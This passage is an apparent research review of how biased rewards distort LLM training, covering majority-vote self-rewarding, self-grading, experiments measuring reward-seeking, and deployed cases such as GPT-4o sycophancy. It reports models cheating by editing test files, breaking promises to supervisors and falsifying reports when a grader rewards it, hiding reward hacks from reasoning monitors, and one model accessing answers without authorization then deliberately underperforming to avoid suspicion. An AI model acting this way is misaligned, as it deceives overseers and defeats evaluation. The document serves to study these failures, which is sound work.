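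He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, apply the exact solution with a KL penalty to this kind of vote. Each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). If β is 1 and each round uses the previous round's model as its reference, the shares change as follows:

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
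| Most common wrong answer | 60% | 80% | 92% | 97% | 99% |
| Right answer | 30% | 15% | 6% | 2% | 1% |

Real training moves only part of the way to the optimum at each step, but He and colleagues prove that the majority answer's share still approaches 100% as long as that answer stays in the lead and its share keeps growing. A right answer that starts with 60% would spread as fast as a wrong one with the same share.

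Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, show that taking more samples for a majority vote removes only its random variation, not its bias. If a question has two possible answers and 60% of samples are wrong, a majority vote of five samples is wrong 68% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 is wrong about 98% of the time.

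Giving partial credit, by setting each sample's reward to the share of samples that agree with it, lowers the average error in the example from 0.90 to 0.58. But the common wrong answer still gets a reward of 0.6, while the right answer gets only 0.3.

*What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) points out a further problem with GRPO: its normalization gives each sample with the leading answer a larger advantage when fewer samples agree. That advantage is 0.82 when the leading answer has 60% of the votes and 2.0 when it has only 20%. Votes are typically scattered on hard questions, and *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the share of wrong majorities rises sharply with difficulty. GRPO therefore tends to reinforce each of these samples most strongly on the questions where the leading answer is least reliable.

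Researchers have proposed many safeguards, such as giving no reward when the vote is too close. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), these reduce the problem, but the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

### Three ways to measure the loop

*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* defines three measures for loops in which the reward comes from the model's own agreement or confidence:

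- Error size is the average distance between the reward that a sample gets and the reward that it deserves. In the example with the 60% majority, it is 0.9.
- Coupling is 1 minus the average distance between the reward used in training and the reward that the policy's own votes would give. It equals 1 when the policy is the only judge.
- Skew is the total under-reward divided by the total over-reward, minus the ratio we would expect if errors had nothing to do with correctness. A negative value means too much over-reward.

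In the example, over-reward averages 0.6 per sample and under-reward 0.3. By the fourth round, the averages are about 0.99 and 0.01. Hardly any right answers are left to under-reward, so almost all the error is over-reward.

To vary the measures separately, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on newly generated arithmetic problems, which it could not have memorized. They began with correct rewards, then flipped some at random, flipped more in one direction than the other, or tied the rewards to the policy's current predictions. Larger errors slowed learning, lowered the final accuracy and eventually made training collapse. With the size of the error held constant, rewarding wrong answers did more damage than failing to reward correct ones. Tying rewards to the policy's predictions helped when the majority answer was right and hurt when it was wrong.

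They also corrected some of the errors in an ordinary majority-vote run. With no corrections, the model ended at 57.6% accuracy. Correcting 10% of the over-rewards raised this to 66.6%, correcting half raised it to 83.1%, and correcting all of them raised it to 96.0%. Correcting all the under-rewards instead raised it only to 74.8%. The number of corrections differed between these runs, so the controlled experiment is better evidence that over-reward is worse than under-reward.

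Randomly rewarding wrong answers did fairly little harm in the experiments by Egashira and colleagues. Voting is probably more harmful because its errors reward the wrong answer the model already produces most often, rather than being spread over all wrong answers.

The proposed remedy is an ensemble of two or more copies of the model, which train on different parts of the data and pool their votes. When the pooled vote is uncertain, the method gives more partial credit and trains on fewer of the majority's samples. At the end, the researchers merge the copies into one model.

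| Source of the reward | Six math benchmarks (Qwen2.5-Math-7B) | Arithmetic (Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 25.7% | 41.5% |
| The model's own written verdicts | 13.4% | 48.3% |
| Majority vote | 33.0% | 57.4% |
| Ensemble | 37.5% | 71.5% |
| True answers | 38.9% | 93.2% |

On the math benchmarks, the ensemble came within 1.4 percentage points (3.6%) of training on true answers. On arithmetic, it was more than 20 points behind, even with four copies. The copies all start from the same model, so they presumably share many of its wrong majority answers, and pooling can't correct those.

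Voting also reduced the share of problems the arithmetic model could solve in 16 attempts. Before training, it got at least one attempt right on 89.2% of problems. This fell to 60.2% after training on majority votes and to 75.8% with the ensemble, but rose to 95.5% after training on true answers. Average accuracy improved in all three cases, so a developer who looked only at that measure would have missed the two declines.

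### The case that self-grading works

For a while, training a model on its own grades can work nearly as well as training it on true answers. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) asked Qwen3-4B-Base whether each of its own solutions to grade-school math problems was correct, and used the log-probability of "Yes" as the reward. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90% and stayed close to the results with true answers throughout training, a finding that held over six runs. Part of such a gain may come from learning to present answers in the expected format, which He and colleagues cite as an explanation for early gains from self-grading.

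There is also a theoretical argument. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, study a model whose reward for an answer is the log-probability that the model itself gives to it. They prove that after T rounds with n training pairs each, the share of prompts on which the model's top answer has a probability of 1 − δ or less is at most roughly

1/(γ × δ × √n) × [ 1/√c + √κ / (1 + √(n × c))^((T − 1)/2) ]

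Here κ is the starting model's average of 1 / (probability of its top answer), which is large when those probabilities are low. The term with κ shrinks exponentially with each round, so even a large κ soon has little effect.

The proof needs three assumptions. The class of possible models must contain the ideal solution to the training objective. For every prompt in every round, the top answer must also have a probability of at least c, and its log-probability must exceed the runner-up's by at least γ.

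The problem is that the theorem defines success as confidence in the model's own top answer, right or wrong. Our question with the 60% majority easily meets the confidence and margin conditions, with c at 0.6 and γ at about 0.69 (the log of 60/30), so by the theorem the model becomes nearly certain of the wrong answer. Repetition can make an unsure model confident, but it doesn't correct a wrong top answer, because the ideal update keeps the answers in the same order. For example, if one round squares the probabilities and rescales them, shares of 60%, 30% and 10% become 78%, 20% and 2%.

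For long answers, the bound may also be too loose to be useful. If each of 100 tokens has a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.00003, and 1/√c is about 190. Even if we ignore constants, each round would need tens of thousands of pairs for the bound to be informative.

A better argument for self-grading is that checking an answer is sometimes much easier than finding it. In Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, checking a solution takes only simple arithmetic. He and colleagues trained small Qwen3 models on their own verdicts for this puzzle. Around step 200, the verdicts became less accurate as the policy began to exploit them, but then recovered, and real performance rose throughout. The performance of a version already trained to follow instructions rose from just over 60% to more than 80%.

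### What happens in long runs

The early gains usually don't last. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 math problems with five rewards based on the model's own votes or confidence. Nearly every setting they tried eventually made the model worse, and even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps. The model collapsed into very short answers when the reward multiplied the probabilities of all the tokens, and into repetitive ones when the reward averaged the model's uncertainty over tokens.

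In *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), a model of the same size trained on majority votes came to answer "1" to almost every problem. Its reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996, close to its highest level, while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. About that share of the problems have 1 as the correct answer.

The 60% example can't explain a collapse this complete. If each question settled on its initial majority, the model would keep every answer that the first vote got right. The majority must therefore have changed on many questions, probably because one network answers them all. "1" is a possible answer to any of these problems, so each time it wins the vote on one, the model gives it more often on the others.

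The results with small datasets fit this explanation. When He and colleagues used 128 problems or fewer, training stayed stable for 600 steps, but with 512 or more it always collapsed. They also trained on 32 problems for which nearly all the initial majority answers were wrong. The majorities stayed wrong, yet the model improved on other math tests. When they trained on 25 problems one at a time and rewarded the model's confidence, the initial result, right or wrong, didn't change on 22 of them, and the model only became surer of it. Two went from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

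Rentschler and Roberts also continued training long after the early gains. Accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, and the solutions filled with empty assurances that the answer was the only logical conclusion. Adding three frozen models from other developers to the panel of judges made the reward smoother but didn't prevent the collapse. Showing the judge the true answer to 1% of the problems largely prevented it.

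Their experiments also compare a judge that changes with the policy with a frozen copy of the starting model. Both led to almost the same accuracy over a run of ordinary length. With two other frozen judges, SmolLM3 and Gemma 3, accuracy peaked and then began to fall, as in other training runs with a fixed judge. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that a judge and a policy that change together can settle on shared shortcuts if nothing outside the loop corrects them.

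### Self-confirming or self-fulfilling

None of these self-grading experiments shows Coate and Loury's whole loop, in which a low opinion leads to a stricter standard, which lowers real quality. The increases in answer length and self-scores come from biases that accumulate. With majority votes, confidence in a wrong answer makes that answer more common, which raises confidence further, but the answer stays wrong.

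In majority voting, as in the labor-market model, J depends on how good the answers already are. Suppose each question has only two possible answers, and the model gets 51% of its samples right on algebra and 49% on geometry. With enough votes, J is 1 for algebra and −1 for geometry, and if the subjects don't affect each other, training pushes accuracy toward 100% in algebra and toward zero in geometry. The tipping point is at 50% accuracy, but unlike the labor-market model, voting involves no expectation about geometry as a subject and no standard that could become stricter.

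The changing judge in Rentschler and Roberts' experiments could in principle have adjusted its standard as the policy improved. They didn't test whether it became stricter about some types of problem than others, but its close match with the frozen copy suggests that any such change mattered little. A direct test would lower a judge's expectation for one type of answer without changing the answers, then check whether the policy learns that type less well and whether the judge still has the low expectation after retraining on accurate labels.

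## Experiments that change what a model believes about its grader

In Coate and Loury's model, workers decide before meeting an employer whether to learn a skill, based on the standard they expect. In the training experiments described so far, a policy changed because a judge had rewarded something it did. An AI model with some idea of what its grader rewards could instead change its behavior in anticipation, as those workers do.

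A model's beliefs about its grader could remove two limits on small biases. Ordinary training does little to increase a feature that the starting model almost never shows, but a model that expects a reward for bulleted lists could put them in every answer before being rewarded for one. Because the expectation can be wrong, a model could also respond to a bias that its grader doesn't have.

### Reward-seeking

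OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in AI models, tested this in July 2026. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader can be an AI judge or test program used in training, an evaluation, or a monitor that watches a deployed model. A model can score well without being reward-seeking if it has learned habits that earn rewards.

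A reward-seeking model and a model that follows the developer's wishes behave differently only when the grader's rewards conflict with those wishes. In one hand-picked example, a user asked a version of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

To create such conflicts, the researchers trained models on thousands of invented memos, news articles and academic papers. The documents described what different authorities prefer in Python code, such as whether to build a list with a one-line "comprehension" or a longer loop. None of the documents showed an AI model following these preferences, because the model under test could then have copied the behavior regardless of who preferred it.

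One copy of a model learned that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops. A second copy learned the reverse. Both then solved the same programming tasks, with no mention of these preferences in the prompt. A companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), defines the result as

grader gap = rate_f(G prefers f, D prefers not-f) − rate_f(G prefers not-f, D prefers f)

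Here f is the feature, G is the grader and D is the opposing authority. If the first copy uses comprehensions in 70% of its answers and the second in 40%, the gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favor. A gap of zero could mean that the model ignores both authorities or that it gives them equal weight.

The experiments also covered single versus double quotation marks and two ways of handling errors. The opposing authorities were users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European Union law.

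### Why the contrast is needed

Earlier versions of the experiment described only one authority, and they failed. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must want to comply, and began using them. Similarly, a model that learns of a grader's preference may infer that users share it and follow it for their sake. Højmark and colleagues call this belief transfer. The contrast blocks this inference by giving users the opposite preference.

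It also cancels the effects of the model's existing habits and of reading so much about comprehensions, since both copies start from the same model and read about both styles. But it can't guarantee that the documents about graders are as believable or memorable as those about users. The researchers matched the two sets for length and structure, but any remaining difference could shift every gap in the same direction. A fixed difference couldn't explain why the gap changes from one training stage to the next.

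### Checks on models with known dispositions

To test whether the gap measures what it should, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, each to please a different authority: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps favored the authority each version was trained to please. For example, the version trained to please the grader favored it over users by 81 points on comprehensions.

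The version that pleased users did worse on three other sets of coding tasks, where it still leaned slightly toward the grader. It leaned less than the original model had, so the measure detected the direction of the change. The researchers attribute the weaker result to weak training of this version, which is plausible, but the measure still only partly passed the check.

Another check used two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had rewarded for passing software tests, and that had learned to cheat by editing the test files. Averaged over the three opposing authorities, the grader gap on comprehensions rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the cheating version. For the other model, Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15. Redwood's researchers had independently got the impression that Kimi took in less of the training.

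The documents never mentioned editing tests. Training that rewarded one exploit apparently made the models more responsive to an unrelated preference they believed the grader had. If this holds more widely, training a policy with a judge that has one exploitable error could also make the policy more sensitive to other biases it expects in the judge, real or not.

### The grader gap during o3's training

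Højmark and colleagues then measured the gap at four checkpoints, versions of o3 saved at successive stages of a reinforcement learning run. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three style choices, six pairs of authorities and two directions.

The grader's advantage over each of the other authorities, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew from the first checkpoint to the last. Gaps between the other authorities changed much less, so the model wasn't simply becoming more responsive to any authority it had read about. The growth was clear on short Python tasks, but on coding tasks that involved an ethical dilemma, the grader's advantage over users more likely shrank than grew.

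The gap may have grown only because the last checkpoint was better at remembering the documents while it worked. It mentioned them more often in its written reasoning, although all four checkpoints could name the grader's preferences almost perfectly when asked directly. The gap still grew when the researchers counted only answers whose reasoning recalled the documents correctly. But this filter kept at most 1.1% of the first checkpoint's answers on each of ten task sets, which leaves little data for the comparison.

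An easier method is to state the conflicting preferences in the prompt. When this was tried, both the early and the late checkpoint shifted toward the grader, but the late one shifted no more than the early one. Højmark and colleagues think that capable models recognize such a prompt as a test and respond to what they think the tester wants. GPT-5.5 did so in one example, choosing the users' style over the grader's. Models wrote that they doubted the implanted beliefs much less often, and a scan of about 80,000 answers found one clear case.

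These are good reasons to prefer the documents. Still, one of the researchers' arguments against the prompt method is that it didn't show the increase they expected. The two methods gave different results, so the trend is less certain than it would seem from the document results alone.

### Honesty that depends on the grader

The style of quotation marks hardly matters, so the researchers ran the same experiment on honesty. In one test, a model needs a restricted tool to finish a programming task, but it gets access only by promising a supervisor not to use the tool. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task no matter what, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

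| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The change of belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and by 68 at the late one.

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents. Learning that the grader rewards finished tasks therefore barely changed its behavior, and most of the gap came from the copy that became more honest. A developer who tested this checkpoint when it expected a reward for honesty would see a fairly honest model and could badly misjudge how it behaves when it doesn't expect one.

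A second test, in which the model faces losses unless it falsifies regulatory reports, gave a similar result. The gap was small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one.

### From implanted beliefs to real training

The graders in these experiments were fictional, and the documents described their preferences in strong, explicit terms. A model in ordinary training would have to work out its judge's preferences from rewards and other clues. It might well notice that a judge always rewards task completion, but it would have a much harder time noticing that a judge picks lists 53% of the time. Nobody has tested how small a bias a model can infer, or how strongly the model would then act on that bias.

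The results for o3 come from a single training run and intermediate checkpoints, so they don't describe the released model. The original gpt-oss-120b was released, though, and its 33-point gap suggests that reward-seeking can survive to the end of development. Most of the tasks were short, and the experiments covered only three style choices and one conflict over honesty. Højmark and colleagues also had to adjust the documents and training recipe extensively before the method worked reliably. If another model showed no gap, they couldn't easily tell whether it didn't seek reward or hadn't adopted the beliefs.

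Some evidence suggests that beliefs implanted this way affect more than coding style. Højmark and colleagues cite work by Marks and colleagues (2025), who taught a model about the preferences of reward models. The model then acted on those preferences, including some that its training had never rewarded.

### Grader awareness without implanted beliefs

Models also reason about graders without being given documents to read. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that the model tends to reason about how its outputs will be graded. The company found only modest effects on behavior but considers the trend worth watching. According to Højmark and colleagues, a monitor of the model's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned grading.

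Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model, reports that the model reasoned about being graded at significant rates, and did not always write this reasoning out. This awareness increased during training and was lower in deployment. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, it communicated differently in coding tasks and its training reward fell. So the representation affected the model's behavior, though mostly its style.

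A model can think about its grader and then ignore it, so awareness of a grader isn't the same as reward-seeking. How much a model writes about graders may also be a poor guide to how much they influence it. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the early and late o3 checkpoints each reasoned openly about graders in roughly 30% of transcripts, but the late one had a much larger grader gap.

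In a more direct case, Højmark and colleagues describe how Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task. It then deliberately submitted a worse solution because it believed someone might check its work and find a perfect score suspicious.

### Half of the labor-market loop

The experiments support the half of Coate and Loury's mechanism in which behavior follows beliefs about the evaluator's standard. They do not test the other half, in which the evaluator changes its standard in response to that behavior, because the graders in the documents gave no rewards and never learned from the model's answers.

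Even the supported half only partly matches Coate and Loury's theory, because their workers decide whether to acquire a skill, whereas a model that switches to single quotes uses an ability it already has. A closer test would be to teach a model that its grader can't tell good chemistry answers from bad ones, then check whether the model puts less work into chemistry and learns less of it in further training.

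Ordinary rewards may correct a model's false belief about its grader if acting on that belief lowers the model's score. They won't correct it if acting on it doesn't affect the score, as might be the case with quotation marks. But if developers retrain the grader on the model's answers, the grader could acquire the preference that the model wrongly expected.

The earlier tipping-point example gives an idea of what this would take. In that example, a retrained judge's bonus for a feature rises with the feature's share of answers. Suppose the judge starts with no bias, and a false belief raises the feature's share from 1% for one round. If the share reaches 60% in that round, it falls back to about 1% over the following rounds. If it reaches 70%, it climbs to about 95%, even though later policies no longer hold the belief.

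## Cases from deployed systems

Distorted rewards have also caused odd behavior in products that hundreds of millions of people use. In these cases, nobody had introduced the bias on purpose or kept an unbiased score for comparison, so developers had to work out the cause afterward.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

In November 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5.1, users complained that it was overfamiliar, and the company began checking the model's answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked colleagues to include both words in the check. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT since the launch and "gremlin" 52% more common. The company didn't find this especially alarming.

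The habit became more noticeable a few months later, with GPT-5.4. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the system prompt (standing instructions to the model) for one of these, "Nerdy", described a playful, enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so these mentions were about 78 times as common per response with Nerdy as without it.

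The playful prompt could explain part of this, but mentions had been growing from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected the training. It used Codex, its coding tool, to compare answers to the same training tasks with and without the creature words. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score answers with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets it audited.

That reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present. Yet OpenAI found that use of the words rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. For example, if the share of answers mentioning goblins had risen from 8% to 16% with the prompt, it would have risen from about 0.1% to 0.2% without it.

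OpenAI then describes a feedback loop in which the model produced the rewarded words more often, and some of its outputs became examples for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate sample answers. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also suspiciously common, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

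OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. Although GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, it still mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 had. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that when an OpenAI researcher asked for a unicorn drawn in keyboard characters, the result looked more like a goblin. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex telling the model not to mention creatures unless they were clearly relevant.

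### What OpenAI measured and what it inferred

OpenAI measured how much the use of creature words rose and what share of them came from Nerdy. It also found that the reward favored these words in most datasets and that their use rose in parallel without the Nerdy prompt. It inferred that the reward caused the rise and that the habit spread from Nerdy to the model's other responses. This is reasonable, but OpenAI reports no comparison run without the Nerdy reward, and some other part of training could have made creature words more common both with and without the prompt.

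The original preference may also not have been slight. The 76.2% is a share of datasets, so a tiny advantage for goblins would count the same as a huge one. OpenAI describes "particularly high rewards" for creature metaphors.

The reward may not have favored the creatures themselves. It was meant to encourage playfulness, and answers with goblins were probably more playful in other ways too. Goblins could have spread as lists did in the example of careful and careless answers, by appearing in answers that scored well for another reason. To check, OpenAI could replace the goblin in an answer with another metaphor and score the answer again.

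The published figures don't show how common the words were before the increase. A rise of 175% means 2.75 times as many mentions of goblins, which is trivial if one answer in a million mentioned them before, but very noticeable if one in a hundred did. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Verbal tics in frontier language models* that longer responses give any phrase more chances to appear, and OpenAI doesn't mention adjusting for length.

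We also can't tell how much each step contributed. GPT-5.5's extra mentions of goblins may have come from the recycled examples, from the Nerdy reward if it was still in use when training began, or from both. Comparing GPT-5.5 with later models may not separate these causes, because OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data at about the same time.

### Does a habit stay with its prompt?

Researchers outside OpenAI have since tested how far such a habit spreads beyond the system prompt used in training. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained small models on answers that always included the word "goblin", using a different system prompt for each model. Llama 3.1 8B, when trained with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", used the word in 60.1% of answers with that prompt and 50.5% with other prompts.

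A "Playful Mentor" prompt, which sounds a lot like Nerdy, gave a very different result. After training with it, goblins were 61.9 percentage points more common under that prompt than under others. Zhao and colleagues propose that a model has a default persona that influences its behavior under every prompt. In their account, training changes this persona if the training prompt produces a similar one, and otherwise mostly changes how the model behaves under that one prompt. Across 120 models trained on goblins or one of three other behaviors, habits did tend to spread less when the model's internal representation of the training prompt was further from the default.

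Sycophancy learned under one system prompt also spread more to other prompts when the model had first learned to say "goblin" with no system prompt. The gap in sycophancy between the prompt used to train it and other prompts fell from 20.7 to 7.4 points.

By this account, a habit learned under a personality as distinctive as Nerdy should have stayed mostly within that personality, unless something else in training, such as the recycled outputs, helped it spread. But these goblin models learned by imitating examples, without rewards. In a separate reinforcement learning run, Zhao and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B programming problems and a checker that it could fool by defining its own test. The model learned to cheat in 49.8% of its answers under the training prompt, and it cheated in 53.6% under a prompt that prohibited cheating. So a habit learned from rewards can spread almost completely to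 other prompts, as OpenAI inferred for goblins.

### The GPT-4o rollback

A year before the goblin post, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, because it was too sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on May 2, a week after the update's release.

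The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of the model's answers. It also changed how the model used memory and brought in newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Changing the weights of two rewards can reverse the direction of training even if neither reward changes. Suppose the primary reward scores a flattering answer 0.2 lower than a frank one, while the thumbs reward scores it 0.3 higher. The flattering answer's total is then 0.10 lower if the thumbs reward has 20% of the weight, and 0.05 higher if it has half. With β at 0.1, training would multiply the odds of flattery by about 0.37 in the first case and 1.65 in the second. OpenAI hasn't published the real weights or score gaps, but Shapira and colleagues' theorem predicts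 that sycophancy grows once the total reward favors it.

The new version did well in OpenAI's standard tests and in an A/B test with a small share of users. Such tests rely partly on thumbs ratings and side-by-side preferences, so they share much of the bias that the new reward had introduced. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its launch process. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. OpenAI went with the test results over the testers' impressions, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

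The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

Users supplied the thumbs ratings, so this case concerns a human bias more than an AI judge's. Separate evidence suggests that people like being agreed with even when it does them no good. Wu and colleagues cite experiments by Cheng and colleagues (2026) with 2,405 participants, in which advice that validated people made them less willing to repair a conflict and more convinced that they were right. Participants still preferred the assistants that gave this advice and trusted them more.

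OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't report removing the changes one at a time to see which mattered. The reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably contributed, but how much is unknown.

Afterward the company added sycophancy tests to its launch process and promised to let behavioral problems block a release even when the metrics look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing and consider an early trial phase for volunteers. Its first statement had also promised users a choice of several default personalities. ChatGPT later offered one called Nerdy, and the reward used to train it led to the goblins.

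### "Delve" and other overused words

Language models also overuse more ordinary words, such as "delve" and "intricate". Some of these words have become much more common in scientific writing since ChatGPT appeared. Wu and colleagues cite an estimate, based on these changes in vocabulary, that language models processed at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts published in 2024.

A common explanation is that the people who compared answers for RLHF slightly preferred these words. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested this explanation in two steps. They first had two versions of Llama 3.2 3B continue 9,853 biomedical abstracts from 2020, one version from before preference training and one from after. "Underscore" appeared 4.3 times per million words in the earlier version's text and 124.9 times in the later version's, a 29-fold increase. "Nuanced"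 rose by an even larger factor, but that factor is imprecise because the word appeared only about once in the earlier version's 2.3 million words.

The later version had also gone through instruction tuning (training on examples of following instructions) and safety training. Juzek and Ward argue that neither is known to cause overuse of particular words, which makes preference training the most plausible cause, but their comparison can't separate the effects of the three steps. Their earlier paper, *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), lists other possible causes, such as the choice of algorithm and the settings used to generate text.

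For the second step, Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people, mostly from Africa, because technology companies often hire raters in the Global South. Participants saw pairs of abstracts with similar content and length and chose one from each pair. One abstract had many of the words that had increased, and the other had few. The researchers left out "delve" and other notorious examples, since people may have learned to dislike them. After they excluded careless participants, 4,039 choices remained, and 52.4% favored the abstract with more of the words.

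The 52.4% preference is close to the invented 52.5% in the earlier examples, but it may not be real. The significance test treats all 4,039 choices as independent, although each person made up to 20 of them and each pair of abstracts came up about 135 times. Juzek and Ward also report a regression that accounts for this repetition, and its estimate is again 52.4%. However, they test that estimate against zero, when the relevant comparison is 50%. Their figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the result is compatible with no preference.

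The result for "nuanced" also fits the theory poorly. Participants chose the word-heavy abstract only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", even though the word's use had increased more than that of most others. Juzek and Ward noticed this only afterward and suggest that the word may have stood out to participants.

Even if the preference is real, it may be too small to explain the increase. In the earlier example with β at 0.1, a preference of about this size made a rare feature only 2.7 times as common. A 29-fold increase would need a β of about 0.03. The preference is also for a whole set of words, so the preference for any one of them is presumably smaller. Stronger selection, repeated rounds or other parts of training could account for the rest of the increase.

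Experiments that planted a bonus for particular words, such as those of Wang and colleagues, show that rewarding words can spread them. But no one has shown that the preferences of the people who rated Llama's or ChatGPT's answers caused these particular words to spread. Preference training is a plausible cause of the spread of "delve", but the evidence is only suggestive.

### How the cases compare

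| | Creature words | GPT-4o sycophancy | Overused words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original preference | Size unknown; present in 76.2% of datasets | Size unknown | About 52.4% in a simulation, possibly none |
| Selection pressure | Not published | Not published; the primary reward lost influence | Not published for ChatGPT |
| Feedback into later models | Yes, through fine-tuning data | None reported | Possible, through text that models helped write |
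| Time to discovery | About four months from the first count to the retirement of Nerdy | Two days after the full rollout | More than a year after ChatGPT's launch; cause still uncertain |

None of the cases supplies both a reliable preference and the selection pressure, so we can't use them to check the formulas.

The two cases differ most clearly in how long the problem lasted. GPT-4o's sycophancy appeared in one update and was strong enough for OpenAI to recognize it within days, before a later model could learn from it. Mentions of goblins increased from one model to the next, and each increase looked like a harmless quirk. By the time OpenAI found the cause, it was already training the next model. Developers that train models in overlapping generations have little time to catch a slowly growing habit before the next model learns it.

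### What these accounts can establish

Developers can examine reward scores, training data and intermediate models that outsiders never see, so no outside researcher could have discovered that the Nerdy reward favored goblins. From these records, a developer can show that a reward favored a habit and that the habit grew while the reward was in use. To show how much of the growth the reward caused, the developer would have to repeat the training with only that reward removed, which is expensive for a large model.

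Developers also choose which cases to publish, and frequent mentions of goblins are easy to admit to because they are funny and mostly harmless. Anyone can count them by searching for the word. If a reward slightly favored overconfident answers or one side of a political question, there would be no single word to search for, and users might not notice.

Training can also make a problem less visible without removing it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, separate from any production model, that applied training directly to the model's written reasoning. Terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent, but the share of reward hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

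Published cases are a poor guide to how often small biases grow, because developers have little reason to investigate a preference that stays small. OpenAI looked into mentions of goblins in its models' responses because a researcher happened to have seen a few, and it traced them to a reward only after they had become much more common.

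## Tests of remedies

A judge's slight preference reaches the trained model through several steps. A remedy that blocks one step also tests its role, because a habit that then stops growing depended on that step. Researchers have given many remedies only an easier test, in which a corrected judge scores a fixed set of answers and no model trains on the scores.

| What the remedy changes | Remedy | Evidence so far |
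|---|---|---|
| The judge | Activation steering, hidden authorship, separate verdicts on each quality | Fixed test sets |
| The judge | Training with uninformative cues | Multiple-choice questions |
| The judge | Edited neurons, length penalties | Policy training |
| The panel | Debiasing toward a consensus | Fixed test sets |
| The panel | Averaging and disagreement filters | Policy training |
| Selection | Rubric dropout, early stopping, KL penalties, fixed anchors | Policy training |
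| Feedback | Outside labels, judges from other developers | Policy training, mostly with answer keys or stronger models in place of people |
| Feedback | Filtering reused outputs | One deployed case, no controlled test |
| Feedback | Renewing the judge | Mostly fixed test sets |

### Correcting a judge that compares answers

Activation steering adds a fixed vector to a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested it against self-preference. Llama 3.1 8B compared its own news summaries with GPT-3.5's, and a majority vote of three other models decided which summary was better. The researchers built one kind of vector from the average difference in activations between unbiased and biased verdicts, and found another kind by optimization. They also tried a reminder in the prompt and fine-tuning with DPO.

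The table shows how often each method reversed Llama's original vote. Only the votes in the first column of figures needed reversing.

| Method | Wrongly chose its own | Rightly chose its own | Rightly chose the other |
|---|---|---|---|
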